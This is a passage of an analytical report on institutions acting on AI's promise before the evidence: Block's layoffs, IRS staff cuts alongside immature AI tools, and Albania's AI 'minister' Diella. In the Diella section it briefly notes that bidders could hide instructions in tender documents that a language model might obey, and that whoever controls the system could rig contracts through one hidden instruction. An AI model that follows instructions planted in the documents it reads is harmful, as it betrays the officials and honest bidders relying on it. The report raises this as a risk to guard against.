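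Failures to control fraud can take even longer to appear in a company's accounts. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Jack Dorsey’s Block settles Cash App fraud claims with 46 states* that Block agreed in July 2026 to pay $45 million to 46 states over its handling of fraud on Cash App. Block has since disclosed a tentative deal to pay more than $760 million to end a US Department of Justice investigation into claims that it ignored fraud on the app, according to Law360's *Block Seeks $764M Deal To End DOJ Cash App Fraud Probe*.

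These cases almost certainly concern conduct before the 2026 layoffs, since such investigations usually take years. For the same reason, any weakness the layoffs created might not become public until the end of the decade. Suppose a fraud team of 100 people investigates 5,000 suspicious accounts a month, and the company replaces 60 of the staff with software that misses one bad account in ten. The company immediately saves 60 salaries, and the missed accounts keep producing fees until customers complain, so the change may look like a complete success in the first year.

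Ahuja said one principle behind the February cuts was to preserve Block's compliance and risk capabilities. The November round then included risk operations. Outsiders cannot judge from quarterly profits whether Block still has enough oversight capacity. They would need to know how many experienced investigators remain, how much fraud the software misses and how often employees overrule it.

### How many companies cut in anticipation

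Dorsey thought most companies were slower than Block to act on AI's potential. But when Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 executives around the world in December 2025, many already reported such cuts. The survey separated cuts that companies made in anticipation of AI from large cuts they made after implementing it.

| What the executive's organisation had done | Share |
|---|---|
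| Made small or moderate job cuts in anticipation of AI | 39% |
| Made large job cuts in anticipation of AI | 21% |
| Hired fewer people than normal in anticipation of AI | 29% |
| Made large job cuts because of actual AI implementation | 2% |

Together, the first two rows show that 60% had cut jobs in anticipation. Large cuts in anticipation were about ten times as common as large cuts after implementation (21% against 2%). This is a fairer comparison than 60% with 2%, because the 60% includes cuts of every size and the 2% only large ones. The 29% had not necessarily dismissed anyone, Klarna's hiring freeze being one example.

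The survey's percentages are shares of organisations, not jobs. If 60 of 100 equal-sized companies each cut 1% of their staff, 0.6% of all jobs disappear. This may be why the survey's figures look so dramatic beside the wider job market. Two months later, Kurtenbach described layoffs by American companies as still at relatively healthy levels. The executives who answered may also have come disproportionately from large companies or those most interested in AI.

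The survey also depends on executives giving the real reason for a cut. An executive whose company over-hired may prefer to say that it was preparing for AI, because that sounds more far-sighted. Such AI washing would inflate the number of cuts made in anticipation of AI, just as it inflates the number of layoffs that companies publicly blame on AI. Srinivasan co-founded the Return on AI Institute and so has a professional interest in persuading companies to measure AI's results before acting, although that does not make the findings wrong.

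Block's layoffs show that it can be hard to choose between the survey's answers. It would be partly right to say that they followed implementation, given Goose and the 40% gain, and partly right to say that Block acted in anticipation, given Dorsey's remarks about where the tools were heading. Some companies in the 21% may likewise have had working tools and some evidence of their value, but not enough to justify the size of the cut.

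The number of companies that regret such cuts is harder to establish, because some reverse them quietly. A researcher would have to find out whether each company was refilling the jobs it had cut, and whether it was doing so because the AI had failed to do them. New hires in sales or AI engineering at Block, for example, would not show regret, because Ahuja said in March that the company would keep hiring in those areas.

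## The US tax agency: staff cut while AI was expected to fill the gap

Block named AI as the main reason for its cuts, but the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects US federal taxes, cut staff as part of a government-wide reduction. Officials cited AI as a reason to expect that the cuts would do no harm. About 31,000 employees, 30% of the workforce, left between January 2025 and January 2026. They included many of the people who built or bought the agency's AI tools or tracked their use.

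### Bessent's forecast

In May 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department includes the IRS, went before a House subcommittee to defend a proposed cut of almost $2.5 billion to the agency's budget. Democrats objected that the cuts would reduce tax collection. Bessent replied that "through smarter IT, through this AI boom" the government could improve collections, which he expected to remain "very robust", according to Reuters' *Bessent says $2 billion cut from IRS technology budget without disruptions*. The IRS had spent about $450 million on processing paper forms the year before, with nearly 6,500 full-time staff. Bessent aimed to bring that cost below $20 million by the end of President Trump's term through automation and policy changes.

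Reuters mentions no study or estimate behind the AI forecast. Treasury may have had one that it did not publish, but the IRS was not collecting much of the data such a study would need. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, gives the fullest account of the IRS's AI tools. The audit found that the IRS required technical performance measures for these tools but had no standard measure of what they achieved, such as the staff time they saved. More than a quarter of the entries in the agency's internal inventory of AI tools listed no expected benefit.

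The forecast also came too late to have caused most of the cuts. The administration first offered IRS employees paid resignation in January 2025 and made a second, more popular offer in April, a month before Bessent testified. IRS managers were carrying out the administration's policy, so the cuts were not anticipatory obedience.

In the same month as the testimony, Treasury told Congress in a letter that it would reduce IRS staff only "in concert with modernization efforts". But IRS human resources officials told GAO that they were not discussing or documenting reduction goals for the agency as a whole or for particular offices. GAO's *2025 Tax Filing* (2026) reports that Treasury refused nobody who applied for the first resignation offer and only nine filing-season employees who applied for the second. The losses depended largely on who wanted to leave, and GAO described the reductions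 as "not targeted or strategic". If officials had planned the cuts around AI, they would have tried to keep people in jobs that the tools could not yet do.

### Who left

The IRS had 31,273 departures, according to the *Snapshot Report* (2026) from its watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). More than 21,000 of them took one of the paid resignation offers. The IRS lost about 33% of its revenue agents, who audit people and businesses, and about 32% of its tax examiners, who review and process returns. It also lost 40% of employees aged 55 or older and 46% of its senior executives. About 2,000 new hires reduced the net loss to 28%.

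These percentages are measured from an unusually high staffing level. The IRS used extra money from the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 to expand its audit and collection staff from 20,098 in September 2023 to 27,217 a year later. By January 2026 it had fallen to 17,517, about 13% below the 2023 level, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*. The extra enforcement money ran out in December 2025, so the agency would probably have had to cut these staff even without the resignation offers.

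Heckman (2026) reports in *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities* that TIGTA has since described the agency's total headcount as "consistent with historical staffing" levels, but also found that many experienced employees had left. If the agency returned to its old size by losing its most experienced people, it has less expertise than it had before it grew.

The technology department, which would have to deliver the improvements Bessent described, lost 29% of its staff. The IRS moved another 1,143 of the department's employees to the chief operating officer's staff, bringing the total reduction to 42%. Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026) repeats the chief information officer's estimate of about 40%, which is close to the department's total reduction but overstates the share of its staff who left the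 agency.

### What the AI tools could do in June 2025

A month after the forecast, the IRS's inventory listed 126 active AI uses, up from 10 in 2022. Part of the growth came from late reporting, because 43 of the projects had begun before the first public list appeared in August 2022 but were not added to the internal inventory until 2023 or later. The agency was operating 49 of the 126 and still developing the other 77.

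| Purpose | Operating | In development |
|---|---|---|
| Helping taxpayers | 17 | 7 |
| Finding fraud and unpaid tax | 18 | 25 |
| Making internal work more efficient | 14 | 45 |

Most of the tools for helping taxpayers were in use. Voice bots and chatbots handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season, five times as many as in 2024, but that count does not measure how many taxpayers got the answer they needed.

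The enforcement tools mattered most for Bessent's claim about collections. Most of them give a tax return a risk score or recommend an audit. An official then decides whether to pursue the case, and an auditor carries out the audit. Suppose 90 auditors each complete 20 audits a year, and half of those 1,800 audits find unpaid tax, making 900 successful audits. If a third of the auditors leave, the other 60 can complete only 1,200. To keep finding 900 cases, the software would have to raise the success rate from 50% to 75%. One IRS official told GAO that the agency might not deploy a model for choosing audits because the programme might no longer have staff to carry them out.

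Automation of paper forms was even less advanced. None of the four tools that the inventory classed as digitising paper tax forms was operating. The IRS also had two tools for modernising old computer code. It expected such tools to reduce its need for programmers who know obsolete languages, one of which is 60 years old. In May 2025 Treasury's chief information officer told GAO that the IRS had paused these projects and was reassessing them, and that he would like the agency to use more commercial AI products. By September 2025 the IRS had retired both tools, while many of its technology staff were leaving.

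### What the lost teams had done

The Research, Applied Analytics and Statistics unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI, about 10% of its staff. Most had designed, developed or overseen AI projects. People who build a model usually know which data it was trained on and where it tends to fail, so their departure makes errors harder to diagnose. Some of these employees later returned, but the unit moved many of them to other work because it had lost so many people elsewhere.

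A separate team under the chief technology officer ran small trials of AI tools, such as ones that write computer code, to see whether they would be useful across the agency. These trials were one of the IRS's ways of testing whether AI could do what was expected of it. By May 2025 half the team had left and the agency had let two support contracts lapse. The chief technology officer then paused or suspended support for 10 of the team's 11 projects.

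The AI governance team, which maintained the inventory of AI tools and helped other offices follow the rules on AI, lost over three-quarters of its staff, including contractors. In its quality reviews, staff met the people responsible for each tool and checked that the inventory described it accurately. The team suspended these reviews in early 2025 because it was short of people. It also began accepting entries with little more than a tool's name, a contact and the office using it. GAO found that 62 entries had at least one quality problem.

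An inaccurate inventory weakens every later check. Federal rules require extra safeguards for AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, and to apply them, officials need to know which tools exist and how each office uses them. For example, the IRS built one model to choose returns for research audits, and two other offices later used it to choose audits of people likely to owe tax. The inventory had a single entry for all three uses. GAO argued for separate entries because a new use can bring new risks, but IRS officials disagreed, saying the three uses had similar goals.

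The procurement office, which helped the agency know what it had bought, lost over 40% of its staff in May and June 2025. About 80% of the agency's AI uses involved contractors. When Treasury and the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting body, asked officials to justify individual contracts, the people who best understood the technical details had often left. The agency also cancelled the contract for a translation tool without consulting the officials responsible for it. Officials who had used the tool said it had advantages over the agency's other one, such as letting them improve its glossary of tax terms.

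Some gaps in oversight had causes other than the staff cuts, though the cuts left fewer people to close them. IRS officials had not known that ID.me, a company that verifies taxpayers' identities, used AI in its service. The agency had also suspended central reviews of new AI tools in March 2025 because federal guidance was changing.

The IRS also had no plan for replacing the lost skills. It had not worked out which skills it needed for AI, and its short-term hiring plans focused on customer service and audit staff. A hiring freeze and a rule allowing one new employee for every four who left made recruitment harder. Officials hoped to train existing employees instead, which GAO thought would close some but not all of the gaps. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one for a skills plan. In February 2026, it brought back central reviews for its highest-risk tools.

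### Backlogs and rehiring

The 2025 filing season went well. The IRS took 16 days on average to process an individual paper return, down from 20 in 2024. But the season did not test the effect of the cuts, because the IRS required filing-season employees who had accepted paid resignation to stay until mid-May or the end of June. Its processing and customer service offices therefore had about as many people as the year before.

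Results worsened after these employees left. The figures below on paper returns and correspondence come from GAO. Those on phone calls come from the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, as cited in *The Trump administration's IRS cuts undermined filing season performance* (Chen, 2026).

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Average days to process a paper return, end of September | 27 (2024) | 36 (2025) |
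| Individual paper returns waiting, December | 52,000 (2024) | 294,000 (2025) |
| Correspondence waiting, end of September | 6.6 million (2024) | 6.3 million (2025) |
| Average wait for a representative, filing season | 8 minutes (2025) | 14 minutes (2026) |
| Calls to representatives answered, filing season | 70% (2025) | 56% (2026) |

The staff cuts do not explain the whole increase in paper returns waiting to be processed. A government shutdown in October and November 2025 sent home over 70% of the employees who process returns. But processing had already slowed by the end of September, and IRS officials attributed the slowdown partly to the loss of experienced staff.

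The IRS had expected a project called Zero Paper, which scans returns so that computers can process them, to make up for some of the staff losses. The project was behind schedule before the 2026 season, according to Accounting Today's *TIGTA worried about tax season amid IRS staff cuts*. This is the clearest case of premature deference at the agency because, whatever the motive for the cuts, its plans for the season relied on automation that was not ready.

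The agency began trying to rebuild its staff in August 2025, after identifying 16 areas where it might lack critical expertise. It invited back 1,262 employees who had accepted paid resignation, and 422 had returned by January. It also filled 2,287 posts in taxpayer services, 590 of them with people who already worked for the IRS. Recruitment was slowest in returns processing, where paper was piling up. By 1 January the agency had hired only 3% of the 1,900 people it had permission to hire there, Chen reports.

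The IRS had planned for technology to replace clerks, but in February 2026 it was short of clerks and ordered 1,173 employees from other departments, including some from information technology, to help with taxpayer services for 120 days. It later extended most of these assignments. More than half of the employees were in senior or specialist grades, and they kept their usual pay while doing much more junior work. Chen reports that many had no experience of this work and that hundreds failed their first certification exams.

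### Was 2026 the most successful filing season?

Frank Bisignano, who became the agency's chief executive in October 2025, told the Senate that 2026 was "the most successful filing season in IRS history", according to Accounting Today's *IRS CEO touts successful tax season despite cutbacks*. He also argued that the agency could have "less people and better results", News From The States reported. By 10 April the IRS had received about 120 million individual returns and paid about $274 billion in refunds. It was also introducing a large set of tax changes that Congress had passed only the previous July.

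Erin Collins, who heads the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the agency's in-house critic, partly agreed. She wrote in June that the IRS had "performed better than expected in most respects" but that people who needed help "often struggled to get it" (Bramwell, 2026, *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season*). In January, before the results were in, Newsday had reported that Collins would judge the season by how well the IRS helped the millions of taxpayers who ran into problems, and by that standard the agency did not do well.

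Most people file electronically, and computers handle a straightforward return with little help from staff. Chen credits four decades of improvements to electronic filing for the typical taxpayer's smooth experience. That is a success for an old, well-tested form of automation, not for the AI that Bessent expected to make up for the cuts. FedScoop reported that Taxpayer 360, a new AI tool for customer service staff, still had bugs in its pilot, and that the agency did not plan to give it to 5,000 or more staff until after the season. Large refunds are also poor evidence of good service, because the new tax cuts increased them.

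Phone service is harder to judge because the IRS changed its measures. Bisignano (2026) explains in *Written testimony of the Honorable Frank J. Bisignano* that the agency replaced its old measure with a set that covers web chat and automated help as well as calls. Several watchdogs had recommended a change, and the old measure left out much of the help taxpayers receive. But replacing it in the first season after the cuts made comparison with earlier years harder. Bisignano put the average wait below 10 minutes, while the Taxpayer Advocate Service put it at 14 minutes, and the two figures may cover different calls.

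He also reported that representatives spent almost 50% less time idle. In the 2025 season they had spent over 950,000 hours waiting for calls, so there was time to save. But that idle time also kept waits short, because callers get through at once only if a representative is free. The IRS could have used the time it saved to answer more letters, but according to Chen, the amount of unprocessed work that needed a person, including returns and letters, was 17% higher than in the 2025 season.

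### Record receipts and fewer audits

Bessent's forecast looks correct if "collections" means all federal taxes. Taxpayers paid a record $5.3 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. But enforcement brought in only $93.8 billion, less than 2% of the total. Almost all the rest arrives without any action by an auditor, mostly because employers withhold tax from wages and people pay what they report. So total receipts could set a record even if enforcement were collapsing.

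Enforcement revenue fell 5% in 2025 from the previous year's record of $98.7 billion. Audit revenue fell much further, from $10 billion to $6.5 billion, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Audit revenue had jumped 41% in 2024, so the drop from the 2023 level was smaller, at about 8%.

The agency also started 30% fewer audits of individuals than in 2024, and 27% fewer audits of people with incomes above $400,000. Taxgirl (2026) reports that its small-business division stopped opening audits in March 2025 and did not resume before the fiscal year ended, because it did not know what resources it would have.

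Older automation helped limit the fall in enforcement revenue. The IRS had stopped sending some automatic notices during the pandemic, and when it resumed them, revenue from collecting overdue tax rose. CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025* reports that the agency sent about 3.2 million notices to people who had not filed returns, after sending none in 2023. This supports Bessent's general point that technology can bring in money with few staff. But a notice works best when the IRS already has a record of the income, such as an employer's wage report. It is much less useful against a partnership that hides profits in a chain of companies, which an auditor may need months to trace.

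Treasury officials said enforcement revenue rose 12% in the first five months of the 2026 fiscal year, according to Reuters' *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. The figure covers all enforcement, most of which consists of collecting unpaid balances, so it does not show that audits have recovered.

### Why lost enforcement shows up years later

A complex audit can take years. The auditor has to obtain records and question the taxpayer, who may then appeal or go to court before paying anything. Much of the audit revenue in any year therefore comes from cases that auditors opened in earlier years.

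Suppose an office opens 1,000 audits a year, and each brings in $50,000 three years later, so it collects $50 million a year. In 2025 the office loses staff and can open only 700 a year. It saves on salaries at once, and revenue stays at $50 million through 2027. In 2028 revenue falls to $35 million. If managers wait for that drop before they return to 1,000 audits a year, revenue will not recover until 2031.

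Audit revenue at the IRS fell in the first year, so the delay is less clear-cut than in this example. Some audits finish within months, and when auditors leave, their colleagues need time to learn the unfinished cases they inherit. TIGTA still expects the effects of the cuts to become "more apparent over time".

Hiring cannot quickly reverse these losses. Bessent pointed out that training people for the most demanding audits takes years. He presumably meant that recent recruits were not yet bringing in much money, which is a fair reason to expect little immediate harm from losing them. But their replacements will need the same training. The IRS generally has three years after a taxpayer files a return to demand more tax, though it has longer for large omissions and no time limit for fraud. An auditor who finishes training in 2030 will be too late to audit most returns from 2025.

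Some taxpayers may also report less income if they notice that audits have become rarer, and the loss would be hard to see because nobody would have checked their returns. NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026) puts unpaid federal tax at an estimated $696 billion a year. A 1% increase would cost the government about $7 billion a year, twice the fall in audit revenue in 2025.

Fewer audits could also weaken the AI tools. A model that selects returns for audit is trained on the results of earlier audits, which show whether a suspicious return was actually wrong. IRS officials told GAO that with fewer results they might not be able to train new models reliably or update old ones when tax law changes. Congress changed the law in 2025 by creating new deductions for tips and overtime. The agency needs new audits to learn how people misuse these deductions, but it has far fewer auditors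 to carry them out.

Outside auditors may also have less capacity to measure the damage, because the president's 2027 budget request would cut TIGTA's budget by 17%.

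## Albania's AI minister: public authority announced before the system could use it

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a cabinet minister and said it would take over awarding public contracts. No AI system had held such a title before. Nearly a year later the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, and there is no public evidence that it had awarded a contract. Officials seem to have gone on making these decisions, whereas Michigan's unemployment agency let its software make decisions of similar weight by issuing fraud findings with full legal force.

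### What Rama promised

Diella would manage and award every tender in which the government hires a private company, according to Reuters' *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025). Digital Times Nigeria reported that Rama called it "the servant of public procurement" and said decisions on tenders would move from ministries to the system step by step. The goal was to make tenders "100 per cent incorruptible" and let people trace all the public money spent through them.

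Albania had good reason to want an AI minister to oversee public procurement. Awarding contracts has long exposed officials to bribery and threats, as Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* (2025) points out. In recent years the country's special anti-corruption prosecutors, known as SPAK, have arrested a former president, the mayor of the capital and a deputy prime minister, according to Koha. Alfapress, an Albanian outlet summarizing *New York Times* reporting, cites an assessment that Albania's record on the European Union's anti-corruption standards remained "problematic", particularly in construction and tourism contracts.

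Albania hopes to join the EU by 2030, which gave Rama a second reason to make the announcement. The EU's security research institute, EUISS (2025), described the appointment as a bold attempt to showcase innovation.

### From chatbot to minister

Diella started in January 2025 as a text chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it on models from OpenAI and Microsoft, according to GovInsider's *Using bits and bytes to fight corruption*. AKSHI later added a voice and an animated figure of a woman in traditional dress. The actor Anila Bisha has since sued the government, saying it used her face and voice for the minister without permission. The government denies this.

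The chatbot answered questions and guided people to the right service. By mid-2025 it had helped people obtain more than 36,000 documents, although e-Albania's existing software produced them.

This is weak evidence that Diella could judge a tender. Someone who asks a chatbot for a birth certificate wants it to get the answer right and will probably notice if it doesn't. A company bidding for a contract may earn millions from a mistake in its favour. It could also hide instructions in its bid, since language models sometimes follow commands in the documents they read.

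The government has published no test of Diella on real tenders. Kayser-Bril, who heads journalism at the research group AlgorithmWatch, notes in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that the system's workings are not public. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, welcomed the aim of moving procurement online but wrote that the full extent of Diella's abilities was unknown.

### Who answers for Diella

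Rama is legally responsible for Diella under the decree of 12 September by which President Bajram Begaj appointed him prime minister. Under the text quoted by Kayser-Bril, Rama "assumes responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. The president did not call Diella's role a ministerial post, according to AP News' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* (2025). DW reported that Diella was not among the 16 members of the new cabinet whom Begaj approved three days later. Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* explains that the earlier decree had already covered Diella.

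The president probably had little choice under the constitution, which allows only people eligible for election to parliament to become ministers. Only adult citizens are eligible. Gazment Bardhi, who leads the opposition Democratic Party's group in parliament, called the appointment unconstitutional. Sali Berisha, the party's leader, said the party would take the decree to the Constitutional Court, according to Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*.

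Diella still held its title in November 2026 despite the objection. The decree may be hard to challenge because its wording gives a task to a human prime minister and does not appoint a machine to anything. The same wording weakens Rama's claim to have created an AI minister. If Diella has no legal powers of its own, an official or a public body must make the decision binding whenever it "awards" a contract.

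Making Rama responsible is better than making nobody responsible, but a prime minister cannot personally check thousands of tenders. If a road builder loses a contract because the system misread its insurance certificate, the company needs someone who can open the file, see the mistake and change the result. Rama's political responsibility to parliament does not provide the company with such a person.

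### A title without decisions

The appointment's most immediate effect was on parliament. On 18 September Rama played a video in which the avatar described itself as "not here to replace people, but to help them", Fortune (2025) reported. Opposition members shouted and banged on their desks, and the speaker ended the debate after 25 minutes. Parliament then approved the government's four-year programme with 82 votes and almost no discussion. The opposition's protest was as much a cause of the short debate as Rama's video.

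Reports differ on whether Diella then began working on tenders. Public Finance's *Machinery of government* (2026) stated in January that the government had been gradually transferring procurement responsibilities to the system since September. But the same article quotes Thomas Erwin of the consulting firm EY, who said that Diella "doesn't really have agency" and called it "a decision support system for humans". The article adds that people still make the final decisions. In August, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still said that Diella would eventually help monitor purchases and evaluate tenders. Diella may have been assisting officials behind the scenes, a much smaller role than the one Rama announced.

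Rama has also promised 83 AI assistants, which he called Diella's "children", for individual members of parliament. They would transcribe sessions, brief members on debates they missed and suggest replies, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. The government expected them to be working by the end of 2026. Members would keep their own votes, so the assistants would not gain any formal power either.

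In September 2026 Rama told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). This aim is broader than corruption-free tenders, and a good chatbot could partly meet it.

Kazakhstan made a smaller but more definite grant of authority. In October 2025 its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, which owns much of the country's state industry, gave an AI system called SKAI a voting seat on its board of directors. On a board of eight people and one AI system that decides by simple majority, the system's vote changes the result only when the people split four to four. Its analysis could still sway directors who find it convincing, or who would rather not explain why they disagreed with it. But if SKAI is wrong about an investment, directors who know the business can outvote it, a safeguard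 that would be missing if an AI system awarded every public contract in a country.

### Where people decide in a tender

Officials make a series of judgments in each tender, though Rama spoke as if each tender were a single decision. A corrupt official can fix the result at almost any of those judgments. Suppose a ministry wants a new records system that should cost about €2 million.

1. Officials decide what the ministry needs and set a maximum price. If they set it at €4 million, they have created room for €2 million in excess profit before any company has bid.
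2. They write the specification, which says what the system must do and which companies may compete. A rule that bidders must have completed three identical projects may sound prudent, but it could exclude every company except one.
3. Companies decide whether to bid. Some may stay away because the rules look rigged or because someone has threatened them.
4. Evaluators check the documents and score the bids. AI is best suited to this step, but it still involves judgment. Say that price counts for 60 points and quality for 40, and that the cheapest bid gets all 60 while the others get fewer in proportion. Company A bids €2 million and scores 25 for quality, for a total of 85. Company B bids €2.4 million, which earns 50 points, and scores 38 for quality, for a total of 88. Company B wins. If the evaluators had given it 34 for quality, it would have lost.
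5. A losing company can appeal, first to the ministry and then to the Public Procurement Commission. Someone has to decide whether the specification was fair and whether the evaluators had good reasons for their scores. If an AI system did the scoring, the ministry has to be able to explain those scores.
6. The winner does the work. Officials check it, approve payments and agree to any changes, which can raise the price long after the competition is over.

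An AI system that only scored bids would remove one opportunity for corruption and leave the others. If only one company bids, at €3.9 million, and its documents are in order, an honest evaluator would normally let it win. The system could do more if it also compared the maximum price with prices in similar contracts or flagged specifications that only one company could meet. But an official could ignore those warnings unless the system could stop a tender or had to send its warnings to an outside body.

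### The investigation of the agency behind Diella

The allegations against AKSHI show why the earlier steps matter. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that in December 2025 SPAK and investigators obtained measures against eight people, including the agency's director and deputy director. Both were placed under house arrest. A month later, Rama responded that "we have to wait and see."

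Prosecutors have examined 19 AKSHI tenders worth up to about €59 million in total, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). They allege that officials and two businessmen chose the winners in advance, inflated contract values and used threats and violence to make competitors withdraw complaints. They also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen tenders. The Albanian Mechanism's *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate* attributes this remark to one of the businessmen: "The project is 2 million, we'll make it 4."

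If the allegations are true, the group fixed its tenders mainly by setting the price and scaring off rivals, so an AI system that only scored bids would have changed little.

Nobody has been convicted. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged the two officials and two company owners but had not indicted them. A court had approved the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, though an appeals court later overturned some of the measures prosecutors had requested. The suspect tenders do not cover Diella's development. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the investigation was still open when Diella completed its first year as minister.

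The case shows that a system's resistance to bribes depends on the people who run it, though it does not show that anyone tampered with Diella. According to Anliker, writing for a Swiss newspaper, AKSHI controls Diella and reports directly to Rama. Rama is also legally responsible for Diella. A company that suspected the system of favouring a friend of the government would be complaining about software run by the prime minister's own agency. Some of AKSHI's tenders are also classified as state secrets, so the public could not trace them however well Diella worked.

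### The case for replacing corrupt officials

The best argument for Rama's plan is that Diella should be compared with the officials who award contracts now, not with an ideal evaluator. No one can kidnap an AI system or hand it cash. Prosecutors say AKSHI officials received some of their kickbacks as cash hidden in wine boxes. Sheena Thompson, another EY adviser, told Public Finance that people worry too much about AI being a "black box", because nobody can see inside an official's head either. She said one purpose of Diella was to remove human discretion where it does harm.

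This argument would justify using a system that makes many mistakes. Suppose officials rig 100 of every 1,000 tenders, and an AI system would pick the wrong winner in 50 by mistake. The system would be better, partly because it would get fewer tenders wrong. Companies also could not buy its errors, so they would have more reason to compete on price and quality.

However, the argument assumes that nobody can corrupt the system. To rig 100 tenders, people may have to bribe dozens of officials, any of whom might talk. Someone who controls the AI system could rig 1,000 tenders with one hidden instruction. Alfapress asks whether Diella's makers could program it to ignore evidence of corruption. The government says that Diella's decisions will be auditable. Auditing would offer real protection if an independent body kept the records and could rerun the decisions, but much less if AKSHI did the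 auditing.

There are also signs that people can control corruption in Albania. Prosecutors uncovered the alleged scheme at AKSHI, and Dr. Hoxhaj, an expert quoted by Alfapress, said the government had not interfered with their investigation. Some of the warning signs were in ordinary company accounts. Tirana Times reports that one AKSHI contractor made a profit of almost €11 million on revenue of nearly €18 million, a margin of about 60%. Software with no ministerial title could search for such figures across thousands of companies much faster than journalists can.

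Rama's forecast may still prove right, since the models available in late 2026 are far more capable than those AKSHI started with. The government could test this at little risk by running Diella on several years of completed tenders, including the 19 under investigation, and having independent auditors check which ones it flags and which it misses. The government has given up little that it would need for this, as there is no sign that it dismissed procurement staff to make way for Diella, and it could withdraw the title by decree.

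## Why institutions act before the evidence is in

Most of the institutions described so far could have waited for better evidence. Rama could have tested Diella on old tenders before he made it a minister, and Canada could have kept its pay advisers until Phoenix worked. Such haste is common. In *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential—Not Its Performance*, Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) conclude from their survey that companies are cutting jobs because of what AI might soon be able to do.

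Anticipatory obedience explains some of this behaviour, mainly inside organisations, where people guess what their superiors want, but it fully explains few cases. Savings that managers had already counted on, the hope of pleasing investors and a wish to cut staff anyway often explain more, and one decision can have several of these motives.

### Anticipatory obedience in Austria and Germany

The historian Timothy Snyder (2020) argues in *On Tyranny Excerpt* that authoritarian rulers get most of their power from people who give it freely. These people guess what a more repressive government will want and offer it before anyone asks.

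Snyder's main example is Austria in early 1938. Hitler threatened to annex the country, and its chancellor gave in. Local Nazis then seized Jews and forced them to scrub symbols of independent Austria off the streets. People who were not Nazis watched with amusement, and some joined in stealing Jewish property. Snyder argues that this taught the Nazi leadership what was possible. In August Adolf Eichmann set up an office in Vienna to organise Jewish emigration, and in November German Nazis followed the Austrian example with Kristallnacht, a nationwide pogrom.

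Snyder's account implies a mechanism with five steps.

1. People guess what those in power want. The rulers may not have decided yet, or may have no means of forcing anyone.
2. Some people do it unasked, whether from fear, ambition or conviction.
3. Bystanders do not object and some take part, so refusing begins to look odd or dangerous.
4. The rulers see how much they got without giving an order. Snyder calls this "teaching power what it can do".
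5. The rulers demand more and turn what volunteers did into policy. By then the early acts are hard to reverse.

Snyder also cites Stanley Milgram's experiments of 1961, in which most participants kept giving what they believed were electric shocks to a stranger. But an experimenter was telling them to continue, so the experiments are better evidence that people obey orders than that they anticipate them.

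The history of German science helps to separate obeying a command from anticipating one. A law of April 1933 forced universities to dismiss academics who had at least one Jewish grandparent, so a university that dismissed them was obeying a command. In *Science and the Ideology of Race in Western Democracies*, the historian of science Ute Deichmann uses "anticipatory obedience" for what academics did beyond what the law required. Some denounced colleagues or stopped greeting Jewish ones, and some joined the Nazi party, though membership never became compulsory. According to Chemistry World's *Scientific institutions have a long history of anticipatory obedience*, she also applies the term to the German Chemical Society, which, within months of Hitler's rise to power, asked its Jewish staff to resign.

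Few academics objected when German universities dismissed Jewish scholars in 1933. Deichmann's *The expulsion of jewish chemists and biochemists from academia in Nazi Germany* found no public reaction, although liberal scholars had opposed anti-Jewish campaigns at the universities in the nineteenth century. The pharmacologist Otto Krayer was one of a few people who refused to go along. He turned down a post that was vacant because the university had dismissed a Jewish colleague, so others probably had some choice too.

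In the 1930s the political scientist Carl Friedrich described a more general pattern, which he called the rule of anticipated reactions. People often change their plans because they expect someone else to react badly, so the other side has a strong influence without visibly doing anything. Friedrich's example was Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, who said that public opinion had forced the office to change its policy only once. Friedrich objected that officials rarely had to back down because they took the likely reactions of Parliament and the public into account almost daily.

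Friedrich also suggested detecting such influence by looking for occasional reversals. A group that has forced an institution to back down even once probably influences many decisions in which nothing visible happens.

Friedrich's rule covers much more than submission to tyrants. A minister who drops a bill because Parliament would reject it is anticipating a reaction, and this is part of how democracy works. Friedrich describes an ordinary form of influence that can do good or harm, rather than the moral failure Snyder describes.

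### Whose wishes are institutions anticipating?

Applying anticipatory obedience to premature deference is a new use of the term, which Snyder and Deichmann did not develop to explain decisions about AI. The encyclopedia article *Anticipatory obedience* lists examples from business, law firms and the media, but none about AI. *The Age of Pre-emptive Power* (Tumin and Edelmann, 2025) uses a similar-sounding term, "pre-emptive power", for the power of AI systems that act on their own forecasts, such as trading software that moves money within milliseconds. In premature deference, by contrast, people act early, often before the system works at all.

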